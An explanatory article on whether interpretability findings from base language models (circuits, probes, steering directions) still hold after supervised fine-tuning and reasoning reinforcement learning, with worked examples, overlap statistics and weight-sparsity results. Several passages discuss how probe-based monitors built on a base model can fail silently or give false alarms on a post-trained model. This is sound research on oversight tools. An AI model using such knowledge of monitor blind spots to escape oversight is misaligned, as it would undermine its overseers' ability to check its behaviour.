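# Do the internal mechanisms of pretrained language models survive post-training and reasoning reinforcement learning?

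## Training stages and the knowledge that has to carry across them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. In large language models, it has produced specific findings, such as which components retrieve an object mentioned earlier when a later sentence requires it. Each finding describes a checkpoint, which is the saved weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of a model at one moment in its training. Researchers often study a base model, a checkpoint from before the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, but the models people use have been through those stages. Whether a mechanism found in a base model still operates after them has to be tested.

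### How developers make a current model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, developers start from random weights and adjust them over trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as

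$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{PT}}} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \right]$$

where θ stands for the weights, x for a text from the pretraining corpus, and x with the subscript <t for everything in that text before token t. Every token in the corpus supplies its own correction.

Most developers now add a phase of mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually on more specialised data such as code and mathematics. The training objective normally stays the same and only the data change. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family whose mid-training data deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning, to prepare the models for later stages.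 The resulting checkpoint is still a base model by the usual definition, but it has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, so a mechanism it has for following instructions may not have come from ordinary web pages.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers alternating between post-training techniques and tests until the model meets their specifications, so the stages below can repeat.

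Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. The objective is the pretraining objective again, except that, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* sets out, only the tokens of the answer count. For a prompt x and an answer of n tokens, the model's score is

$$\log P_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log P_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log P_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

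and training raises the average of this score over all the examples.

When another model wrote the answers, the procedure goes by the name of distillation.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers, made by people or by a reward model that imitates their judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces answers, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reinforcement learning and trains on the pairs of compared answers. In both methods, the preference applies to a whole answer and doesn't identify the sentence that made it better.

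Reasoning RL, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm for it is GRPO. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains that GRPO compares the rewards within a group of answers, so it needs no second network to estimate how good an answer is. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at a problem and four are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives each right attempt +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all sixteen fail, every difference is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights.

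*On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where the result relates to the player's own moves but arrives only once per game. It compares imitation to watching a grandmaster, whose every move is instructive but whose positions a novice will rarely reach. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the same company, roughly estimates how much information each method supplies. Supervised training supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, while this kind of reinforcement learning supplies about one bit per attempt. By that estimate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known early reasoning model, took in about 5.3 million bits over 5.3 million attempts, far fewer than the number of weights in the model. This limits how much new information the rewards can carry but not how much behaviour can change, because very little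 information may be enough to switch an existing mechanism on in many more situations.

The early stages still took most of the wall-clock time for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for pretraining, mid-training and long-context training of the 32-billion-parameter model, and about 9 days for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (they later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on fewer processors). The order of stages also varies. Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, while its RL-Zero variant went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For the 375-billion-parameter model described in *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) first trained five separate experts by reinforcement learning, then merged their weights, and only then ran SFT. "After post-training" can therefore refer to several different states, so researchers need to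 specify which checkpoint they mean when they claim that a mechanism persists. Both teams released intermediate checkpoints from every stage, which makes such claims testable.

### What researchers look for inside a model

An invented prompt can illustrate most of the terms: "The key is in box C, the coin is in box M, the ring is in box T. Box M contains the". A competent model continues with "coin".

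The model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. In the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 36 layers. At the last word of the prompt, it might encode both that the next word should be a noun and that the box in question came second in the list. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately.

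A feature is a property that the model represents internally, such as "the box in question came second". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, a vector in activation space whose presence tracks or causes the property. Under this assumption, the more the residual stream points along the "second" direction, the more strongly the model represents "second". A circuit is the set of heads, MLP layers and connections that together produce a behaviour. In the example, one head could write box M's position in the list into the residual stream, and a later head could use that position to attend to "coin" and copy it into the answer.

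Researchers can find these directions with probes or sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, trained on labeled activations to predict a property, such as whether the residual stream encodes "second". An SAE is a small network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a dictionary of many thousands. One latent might be active only where a text contains a question about what is in a container.

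A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene in the model's computation. In patching, they take a head's output from a run in which the question concerns box T and paste it into the run about box M. If the answer changes from "coin" to "ring", the head was carrying the place in the list. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, often by substituting its average over many texts, and check whether the model can still answer the box questions. In steering, they add a direction to the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives an example from a model that had come to like cats through training on number sequences. Adding the average difference between its activations and those of the original model turned a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist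 into one about "cat coffee".

### Why training stage is not another kind of scale

Suppose a research team uses patching and ablation to establish the box circuit in checkpoint A, a base model. Another team builds a monitor based on that circuit and runs the monitor on checkpoint B, the chat model that the public uses. The second team's conclusions hold only if the mechanism persists, meaning that it plays the same causal role in B as it did in A.

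Whether findings survive a training stage is a different question from the more familiar one of whether findings in small models hold in large ones, because a training stage starts from the weights that the previous stage produced. If the base model's circuit includes head 12 of layer 9, the chat model also has a head 12 of layer 9, and its weights are the old weights plus whatever post-training added. Researchers can therefore subtract one model's weights from the other's, run both models on the same prompt, or replace one head's output with the other's.

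A larger model does not inherit its components from a smaller one, even when both belong to the same family. Four of the K2-Horizon models were trained on the same 22-trillion-token corpus with the same recipe. The 7-billion-parameter model has 36 layers with 32 query heads each, and the 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers with 64 query heads each. No head in the larger model descends from, for example, head 12 of layer 9 in the smaller. The 3.7-billion and 7-billion models have the same number of layers and heads, but a head in one does not descend from the head with the same number in the other, because each model was pretrained separately from its own starting weights. Their residual streams also differ in width.

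Distillation may cause confusion here because it involves two models. When Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the outputs of larger models, the student's attention heads came from its own base model, since it received text from its teachers but no weights.

The numbering therefore identifies a candidate for "the same component" at each stage. Deciding whether that component still does the same job requires separate criteria for what counts as the same job.

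### Four things that can happen to a mechanism

Suppose the invented circuit has two heads. Head 12 of layer 9 writes the relevant box's position in the order into the residual stream, and head 5 of layer 17 uses that position to fetch the object. A researcher has trained a probe on the base model that reads the residual stream just after layer 9 and scores whether the box came second. The score is about 2 if it did and about 0 otherwise, and the researcher has set the threshold at 1. Post-training then changes the model's weights.

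The circuit may survive unchanged. In that case, both heads still write the same information in the same directions and at the same strength, and the probe still works with its original threshold.

Post-training may instead strengthen or weaken the mechanism. The heads perform the same computation, but head 12 writes a longer or shorter vector along the same direction. If the typical score for "second" rises to 4, the probe still classifies correctly, but anyone who treats the score as a measure of confidence will misread it. If the score drops to 0.8, the probe reports "not second" every time. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would recover the information, but a user who never checks the probe on the new checkpoint will see only negative results.

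Reuse is harder to notice. After training on programming tasks, the same two heads might also track which value belongs to which variable, or become active during the model's own reasoning when the user hasn't asked about a box. The probe would still identify the position in a list correctly, but a high score would no longer always mean that the user is asking about the second box. A monitor that relies on that interpretation would raise false alarms, and retraining the probe on box prompts wouldn't help, because it already works on those prompts.

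Finally, training may replace the circuit or create a mechanism where the base model had none. A reasoning model might learn to write out the contents of every box before answering, then copy from that text with a different set of heads. If head 12 stops writing the place in the list, the probe fails and the change is visible. The change is harder to detect if head 12 still writes the place but no later component reads it, because the probe remains fully accurate even though the answer no longer depends on head 12. Only an intervention would reveal this, since ablating head 12 would leave the answers intact. A probe built on the base model has no direction for a wholly new mechanism, so a lack of signal from the probe is not evidence that the mechanism is absent.

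Good accuracy on box prompts could therefore come from an unchanged circuit, a reused one, or a replacement that left the old signal in place.

### The early expectation

Research on fine-tuning from before 2025 mostly pointed one way: fine-tuning adjusts abilities that the model already has and seldom builds new ones.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, tested this in small models whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count given letters in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b, on data where b occurred exactly once more often than a. A model could therefore get the right answer by counting a and adding one. Models that had little practice with b in pretraining seem to have done roughly this. A linear probe could still read the count of a from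 inside the fine-tuned model, and when fine-tuning used a small learning rate (the size of each training step), deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the original ability. Jain and colleagues called the part that fine-tuning added a "wrapper".

They also trained models to write short stories and then fine-tuned them not to write plot twists. Under one procedure, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12 per cent, the same as for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After only 30 steps of training to bring twists back, the share was 56 per cent in the fine-tuned model and 31 per cent in the control. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept the ability to write twists even when it wrote no more of them than the control. However, fine-tuning did change the underlying computation with a larger learning rate and no shortcut such as "a plus one" in the data.

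In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a full-sized language model, LLaMA-7B, and found a circuit of 72 attention heads that names the object in a given box out of seven. With every other head ablated, the circuit reached 66 per cent accuracy, the same as the whole model. They then tested the same 72 heads, matched by number, in three fine-tuned descendants. The heads recovered 97 per cent of the full model's accuracy in Vicuna-7B, which had trained on user conversations, and 88 to 89 per cent in two models that had trained on arithmetic and become better at the box task. Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism. That is a fair reading, but when they searched for the circuit afresh in the arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, roughly a superset of the original, so fine-tuning had also added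 heads to the circuit. They acknowledge that they tested only one task and three fine-tuned models.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* sums up the earlier literature in the same terms, but warns that models fine-tuned on a narrow subject may be poor stand-ins for models that have been through broad chat training. The same caution applies to the early expectation. Jain and colleagues restricted their claims to fine-tuning on a smaller dataset, at a learning rate often ten to a thousand times below that of pretraining, whereas the SFT stage alone of the largest K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens. Neither of the two early studies looked at reasoning RL.

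More recent findings are mixed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites evidence that directions for backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, already exist in base models and that training mainly puts them to use. It also cites a circuit analysis in which new attention heads for reasoning appeared during SFT and distillation, but far fewer appeared under GRPO. The view that post-training mostly modulates what pretraining built is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. It has held up fairly well for small, gentle fine-tuning, but there is much less evidence for it in the training that current models receive.

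## What makes a circuit the same circuit after further training

Because the same 72 heads still recovered most of the accuracy after fine-tuning, Prakash and colleagues concluded that the box circuit had persisted. Jain and colleagues judged that an ability had survived if a few steps of retraining restored it. A model could meet either standard without meeting the other. Before calling a circuit in a chat model the same as one in its base model, a researcher might require the same components, the same internal representations, the same algorithm, the same function, or continuity through training. Each requirement, used alone, leads to the wrong conclusion in some cases.

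### Descent and function

Every attention head in a chat model descends from the head in the same position in its base model, even if it now does something unrelated. Every circuit in a post-trained model therefore meets the criterion of descent, including one that training formed from heads that had never interacted.

Researchers can use descent to decide which attention heads to compare before and after further training, but descent doesn't establish what those heads do now. Biologists face a similar problem when they compare organs. A bat's wing and a human hand are homologous, meaning that both derive from the forelimb of a common ancestor. Anatomists can therefore match their bones, even though bats use the wing to fly and people use the hand to grasp.

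A stricter version of descent requires that some set of heads, not necessarily the original ones, performs the task at every checkpoint between the first and the last, and that this set changes only a little from one checkpoint to the next. A circuit can fail this test, so passing it is informative. But small changes add up. If each checkpoint keeps 95 per cent of the heads in the previous checkpoint's circuit, and lost heads never return, only about 8 per cent of the original heads remain after 50 checkpoints.

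Sameness of function requires only that both checkpoints perform the task equally well. The wings of birds and insects would meet this standard, although they evolved separately. Two of Jain and colleagues' letter-counting models, one that counts b and one that counts a and adds one, would also meet it if the shortcut gives the right answer on the test strings. Equal accuracy shows that an ability survived, but the computation behind it may be entirely different.

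### Components and representations

Much circuit research uses the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model reads a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers often describe the circuit for such a task as a set of edges, which are connections that carry the output of one head or MLP to the input of another.

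The simplest way to test whether two circuits are the same is to check whether they contain identical edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, show that two circuits from the same unchanged model can fail this test. They searched GPT-2 for a set of edges that could perform IOI with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for choosing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both reached 100 per cent accuracy, but they shared only 96 edges. As the team extended the search to 20 circuits, the circuits had fewer and fewer edges common to all of them.

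The weights were the same throughout, so a criterion that requires identical edges would wrongly imply that GPT-2 had lost the circuit. The penalty pushed the circuits apart by design, so we can't infer from this result how much two ordinary searches would differ. The result does show that the absence of the old edges is weak evidence that a mechanism has gone. Finding identical components can also wrongly suggest that a mechanism has survived, because the same two heads may now perform a different function.

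A researcher could instead require that the model still represents a property with the same direction. Suppose post-training changes the direction in which head 12 writes "second" and adjusts head 5 to read the new one. The same heads then pass on the same information, and ablating them has the same effect as before, but the old probe fails. Conversely, the old direction may survive even though no later head still reads it. Researchers therefore need a causal test, in which they add or remove the base model's direction in the chat model and check whether the answer changes as it did in the base model.

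### Algorithm

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, offer the best-known evidence that an algorithm can outlast the heads that carry it out. They studied pretraining only, using Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved checkpoints per model over 300 billion tokens. They extracted circuits from models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks:

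- IOI.
- Choosing the pronoun that fits a name, such as "he" for Paul.
- Completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.
- Matching a verb to its subject, such as "are" after "The keys on the cabinet".

They found each circuit using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates from gradients how much each edge matters instead of patching every edge in turn. They then kept the smallest set of top-scoring edges that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

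Individual heads often changed function while performance on the tasks stayed stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 started copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences (from "11" to "12", for example) lost that behaviour just as it strengthened in a head in a later layer.

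To check whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues divided the IOI circuit into three steps. First, some heads detect that a name has already occurred. S-inhibition heads then use that information to steer attention away from the repeated name, here "John". Finally, name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely. For each step, they divided the effect of the expected heads by the effect of all the heads that could contribute. These shares stayed roughly level across checkpoints in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the final step.

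This is good but limited evidence that the IOI algorithm was stable during Pythia's pretraining. If the share is 50 per cent, heads that the description doesn't cover account for the other half of the effect. The team didn't study post-training, and they tested the algorithm's stability only on IOI. They warn that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, might behave differently.

They also found much the same algorithm in Pythia models of different sizes, even though no head in one of those models descends from a head in another. So finding the same algorithm before and after further training doesn't show whether the circuit persisted or whether training destroyed it and rebuilt it with other heads.

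Whether a circuit counts as the same also depends on how finely the researcher describes its algorithm. The description "find the right name and copy it" fits almost any model that can do IOI. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) illustrates the problem with an experiment that post-trains a model so that one behaviour depends on fewer edges. The method repeatedly removes the least important edges and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, to reproduce the original model's outputs through the edges that remain.

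Senthil Kumar then compared the condensed GPT-2 with the original by interchange intervention, a form of patching that checks whether the answer changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. With values from the name-mover heads, the prediction held in 99.5 per cent of cases for both models. With values from the S-inhibition heads, it held in 93.0 per cent of cases for the condensed model and 64.5 per cent for the original. The same intervention on random edges succeeded at most 4 per cent of the time. Only the S-inhibition test showed a difference between the models, and they may still use the same algorithm, since the original may also send the same information through edges that the intervention left alone.

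### Measuring overlap

Studies of components usually report one of two numbers. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared edges by the number of edges in either circuit. Containment divides the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad C(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

Containment and Jaccard similarity both equal 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. They differ most when one circuit is much larger than the other. If the 175 heads that Prakash and colleagues found in the arithmetic models had included all 72 of the original heads, containment would have been 1 and Jaccard similarity only 0.41. Containment shows when a circuit has kept its original heads and added new ones, but a very large circuit will contain almost any small one.

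Either number needs a comparison with chance. If two circuits of a and b edges are random draws from a graph of N edges, they share ab/N edges on average. Take two circuits of 300 edges in a graph of 32,491, about the size of the graph that Chen and colleagues used for GPT-2. By chance they would share

$$\frac{300 \times 300}{32{,}491} \approx 2.8 \text{ edges},$$

or about 0.9 per cent of each circuit. Now suppose that they really share 65 per cent, which is 195 edges. The union has 300 + 300 − 195 = 405 edges, so Jaccard similarity is 195/405, or about 0.48. A value of 0.48 may look mediocre, but here it means that nearly two thirds of each circuit reappears in the other, about 70 times the chance level.

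The overlap expected by chance depends on how the researcher draws the graph. Senthil Kumar's graph of GPT-2 has only 2,041 edges, because it divides the model's connections less finely. Two random circuits of 300 edges in that graph would share about 44, or 15 per cent of each. The same formula gives a chance overlap of about 46 edges for the two circuits that Chen and colleagues found. Those circuits shared 96, roughly double that number but still very few for two circuits that perform the same task in the same model.

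Tigges and colleagues measured Jaccard similarity between sets of heads and MLPs rather than sets of edges. They compared each checkpoint's circuit with those at earlier checkpoints, weighted the most recent ones most heavily, and smoothed the result. Circuits tended to be more stable in larger models, and the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Because of this weighting, a circuit that drifted slowly could score high throughout training. Similarity to the final circuit, measured separately, rose over training but fluctuated more.

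Above-chance overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that they are the same circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using whole attention heads and MLPs as components. With EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, largely because some MLPs appeared in the circuit for almost every task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. A similarity of 0.5 between the arithmetic circuits of a base model and a chat model would therefore be little evidence that a mechanism specific to arithmetic had survived. A researcher would need to show that this similarity exceeds the similarity between the base model's arithmetic circuit and the chat model's circuits for other tasks.

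Smaller units do not solve the problem. When Li and Subramani built circuits from MLP neurons, the circuits became specific to their tasks but varied greatly from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in at least half the examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit, whereas the figure for circuits built from attention heads and whole MLPs was 89 per cent. In a neuron-by-neuron comparison, a circuit could therefore appear to change greatly after post-training when most of the difference comes from the choice of examples.

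### The noise floor

Circuit discovery can return different circuits when it is run repeatedly on the same checkpoint. The size of this variation is the noise floor, and a difference between two training stages is evidence of change only if it is larger than the noise floor.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement and completing a sentence with a later year. In one test, they made 100 versions of each dataset by drawing examples at random with replacement, then reran the whole search on each version.

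The average Jaccard similarity between the resulting circuits was 0.561, where 1 means identical, even though the model had not changed. Similarity was 0.790 with newly generated datasets of the same kind and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Circuits from the instruction-tuned Llama model were about as unstable as those from its base model.

Part of the explanation is that an edge matters more for some prompts than for others. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of single edges in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Discovery methods then apply a cut-off to each edge's average score, so a small change in that score can move the edge into or out of the circuit.

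Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the data. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the year task, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.086, or three shared edges. For IOI, two related methods gave circuits of 6 and 9 edges with a similarity of 0.071, or one shared edge. The IOI figure deserves some caution because both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69 per cent of prompts, so the searches may have failed to find a good circuit. The year circuits matched the full model much better, disagreeing on about 20 per cent of prompts, but they still shared few edges.

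Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard similarity is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Their own average similarity is well below 0.8.

Training adds variation of its own. Senthil Kumar ran the condensation procedure with three random seeds for each of 32 combinations of task and model, then compared the final circuits:

| Task | Containment | Jaccard similarity | Jaccard relative to chance |
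|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.93 | 0.53 | 205 times |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.89 | 0.68 | 59 times |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 0.95 | 0.83 | 243 times |
| Completing Python documentation | 0.94 | 0.76 | 45 times |

The IOI row shows why it helps to report both measures. Containment of 0.93 means that the smaller circuit usually lies almost entirely inside the larger one, so circuits from different seeds differed mostly in how many edges they kept. The Jaccard similarity of 0.53 alone could suggest that half the circuit depends on the choice of seed.

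Each seed trained its own adapter, so these figures combine variation in the search with variation in the training and do not give the noise floor for an unchanged model. They are still useful for studies of post-training because they indicate how much circuits can differ when the same procedure starts twice from the same checkpoint. A difference between one base model and one chat model might be particular to that training run.

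A sound comparison therefore runs the search several times at each checkpoint, resampling the prompts each time. Suppose circuits from the base model have an average similarity of 0.56 to one another, and so do circuits from the chat model. If the average similarity between a base circuit and a chat circuit is 0.54, there is little evidence that training changed the circuit. If it is 0.20, training probably did. A single run at each checkpoint gives one number with nothing to compare it to. Using the same prompts and settings at both checkpoints doesn't solve this, because a deterministic search would then find identical circuits in an unchanged model, with a similarity of 1, even if the result depended heavily on those prompts.

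The noise floor also limits claims that nothing changed. If repeated runs on one checkpoint differ by 0.44, the method could easily miss a change in a tenth of the edges.

### A graded test

Because the criteria come apart, the useful question is which kind of sameness a particular claim requires.

| What the researcher has shown | What the researcher can then claim |
|---|---|
| **Descent:** the later weights came from the earlier ones | Heads with the same number are sensible candidates for comparison |
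| **Same function:** both checkpoints do the task equally well | The ability survived, by whatever means |
| **Same algorithm:** interchange interventions on the intermediate steps have the predicted effect at both checkpoints, and random edges do not | The explanation of how the model does the task still holds, at the level of detail tested |
| **Same components:** the algorithm is the same, overlap between checkpoints is about as high as overlap between repeated runs on one checkpoint and higher than overlap with other tasks' circuits, and ablating the old heads has the old effect | The circuit persisted, and interventions can target the same heads |
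| **Same representations:** the algorithm is the same, and adding or removing the base model's direction has the old effect | Steering vectors carry over, and so do probes if their old thresholds still classify correctly |

The evidence from Tigges and colleagues supports a claim of the third kind for IOI during pretraining, but not one of the fourth kind, because the heads changed.

The last two rows are independent. Other heads may start writing "second" in the same direction, in which case the probe still works but the old list of heads is out of date. The same heads may also switch to a new direction, which leaves the list correct but makes the probe fail. Reusing a monitor requires the evidence in the last row and a test on ordinary conversations and reasoning, where other uses of the direction could cause false alarms.

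## How much the weights change under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Researchers can compare a post-trained model with its base model by subtracting one set of weights from the other, without running either model. In published checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning usually changes most of the stored weights, while reinforcement learning leaves between a third and nine tenths of them exactly the same. If small weight changes meant small changes in mechanism, this would be a reason to trust base-model findings after reinforcement learning.

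### Four measures of weight change

Take one weight matrix, W₀ before a training stage and W₊ after it, and call the difference ΔW. The relative norm gives the size of the difference as a fraction of the original:

$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W_0\|_F}$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The share of unchanged parameters, also known as update sparsity, ignores size and counts entries. For a model with n parameters θ, it is

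$$1 - \frac{\#\{i : \theta_i^{+} \neq \theta_i^{0}\}}{n}$$

Two further measures use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W_0 = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, v, multiplies it by a singular value, σ, and writes the result along an output direction, u. The principal directions are those with the largest singular values. Principal angles measure how far they have turned. If the columns of U₀ and U₊ are the top k output directions before and after training, then

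$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i\!\left(U_{0,k}^\top U_{+,k}\right)$$

and the same formula with V gives the angles for the input directions. For the drift of the singular values themselves, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, use

$$\frac{\|\sigma(W_+) - \sigma(W_0)\|_2}{\|\sigma(W_0)\|_2}$$

An invented example shows how far the measures can disagree. Suppose that training exchanges the two outputs of a small matrix:

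$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Measure | Value here | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relative norm | 1.41 | Where the change lies, and whether it affects the output |
| Share unchanged | 0 | How large each change is |
| Principal angles (k = 1) | 90° for outputs, 0° for inputs | Changes outside the top k, and rearrangements within it |
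| Singular-value drift | 0 | Any change of direction |

The strongest input now drives a different output, yet the singular values are still 3 and 1.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after training. By their count, 68.5 to 96 per cent of parameters did not change during reinforcement learning or preference training, compared with 6 to 15 per cent during supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 per cent were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. The changes were spread evenly over almost all the matrices, except the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The updates had over 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank (the number of linearly independent rows or columns in a matrix).

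The team then retrained the starting model, updating only the parameters that had changed in the full run. With a reinforcement learning method called PRIME, the new model scored 72.2 per cent on a maths benchmark, against 69.8 for the full run, and 90.5 per cent of its weights matched those from the full run. Much of that match is automatic, because the frozen weights had barely moved in the full run. If 77 per cent of the weights were frozen, the same share that barely moved in the public PRIME checkpoint, then only about 59 per cent of the trained weights matched, although all of them agreed to within 0.0001.

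Zhu and colleagues repeated the count on newer models, with a stricter test of "unchanged":

| Starting model | Training | Share unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT on maths and code | 0.6% |
| The resulting SFT model | GRPO on maths and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT on maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO on maths | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on mixed tasks | 38.4% |

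The two 14-billion-parameter models give the fairest comparison, since they started from the same weights and reached similar maths scores.

### How much of the sparsity is rounding

These counts use weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two to three significant decimal digits. The next number above 1.0 in this format is 1 + 2⁻⁷, or about 1.0078. If training raises a weight of 1.0 by less than half that gap, about 0.0039, the saved value rounds back to 1.0.

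The gap is smaller for smaller weights. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change has to reach 0.00006 to register. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth, and their optimiser moves a weight by roughly that much per update. A weight of 0.02 therefore needs about 60 updates in the same direction before its saved value changes. One of their runs had 320 training steps of four updates each. If every update pointed the same way, they could move a weight by about 0.0013, a third of the change needed to alter the saved value of a weight of 1.0. Small updates can add up like this only if the training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, because otherwise each update would be rounded away.

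The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on the rule for counting a weight as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are closer together than that for weights below about 0.002, so this rule misses some changes that appear in the saved file. Zhu and colleagues instead used a relative threshold that is equivalent to checking whether the stored bits are identical. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026, *Sparsity Curse*) applied the 0.00001 rule to DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, and found that reinforcement learning left 77.4 per cent of its weights unchanged. The stricter test gives 53.8 per cent. For a coding model from the same starting point, the figures are 70.3 and 45.5 per cent. In both models, about a third of the weights that the 0.00001 rule counted as unchanged had changed.

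Rounding probably explains most of the remaining sparsity. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared, although a higher rate also makes the changes larger before rounding. Storing the weights in 32 bits is a cleaner test, and Zhu and colleagues cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) for the finding that the sparsity then mostly disappears, with no gain in performance. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to produce updates to most of the weights, but many of the updates are too small to show up when the weights are stored in 16 bits.

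The contrast with SFT remains, because the SFT checkpoints went through the same rounding. The sparsity is also real in practice for a deployed 16-bit model, since a change that rounding erased can't affect its behavior.

### Whether separate runs make the same changes

Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they report, the sets of changed entries had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They attribute this to a bias in the starting model toward changes in certain entries. Rounding could also produce some of the overlap, because updates to small weights are less likely to be rounded away in every run, while the chance figure assumes all entries are equally likely to change. The changed entries also form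 stripes along the rows or columns of the attention matrices, which rounding explains less obviously unless large and small weights are arranged in stripes too.

Two runs can change the same weights in different ways. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of maths models trained by reinforcement learning from a shared start and found that their updates were nearly orthogonal in every layer. Unrelated vectors with that many entries would also be nearly orthogonal, so the runs had no detectable direction in common. This is another sign that a finding may be particular to one training run. Merging two such 7-billion-parameter models, by averaging and similar methods, brought accuracy on grade-school maths below the average of the two, while merging two SFT models raised it, but these results come from only one pair of each kind. Their survey also includes an SFT model with 60 per cent of its weights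 unchanged and a reinforcement learning model with 47 per cent unchanged, so the share of unchanged weights does not reliably indicate which method a developer used.

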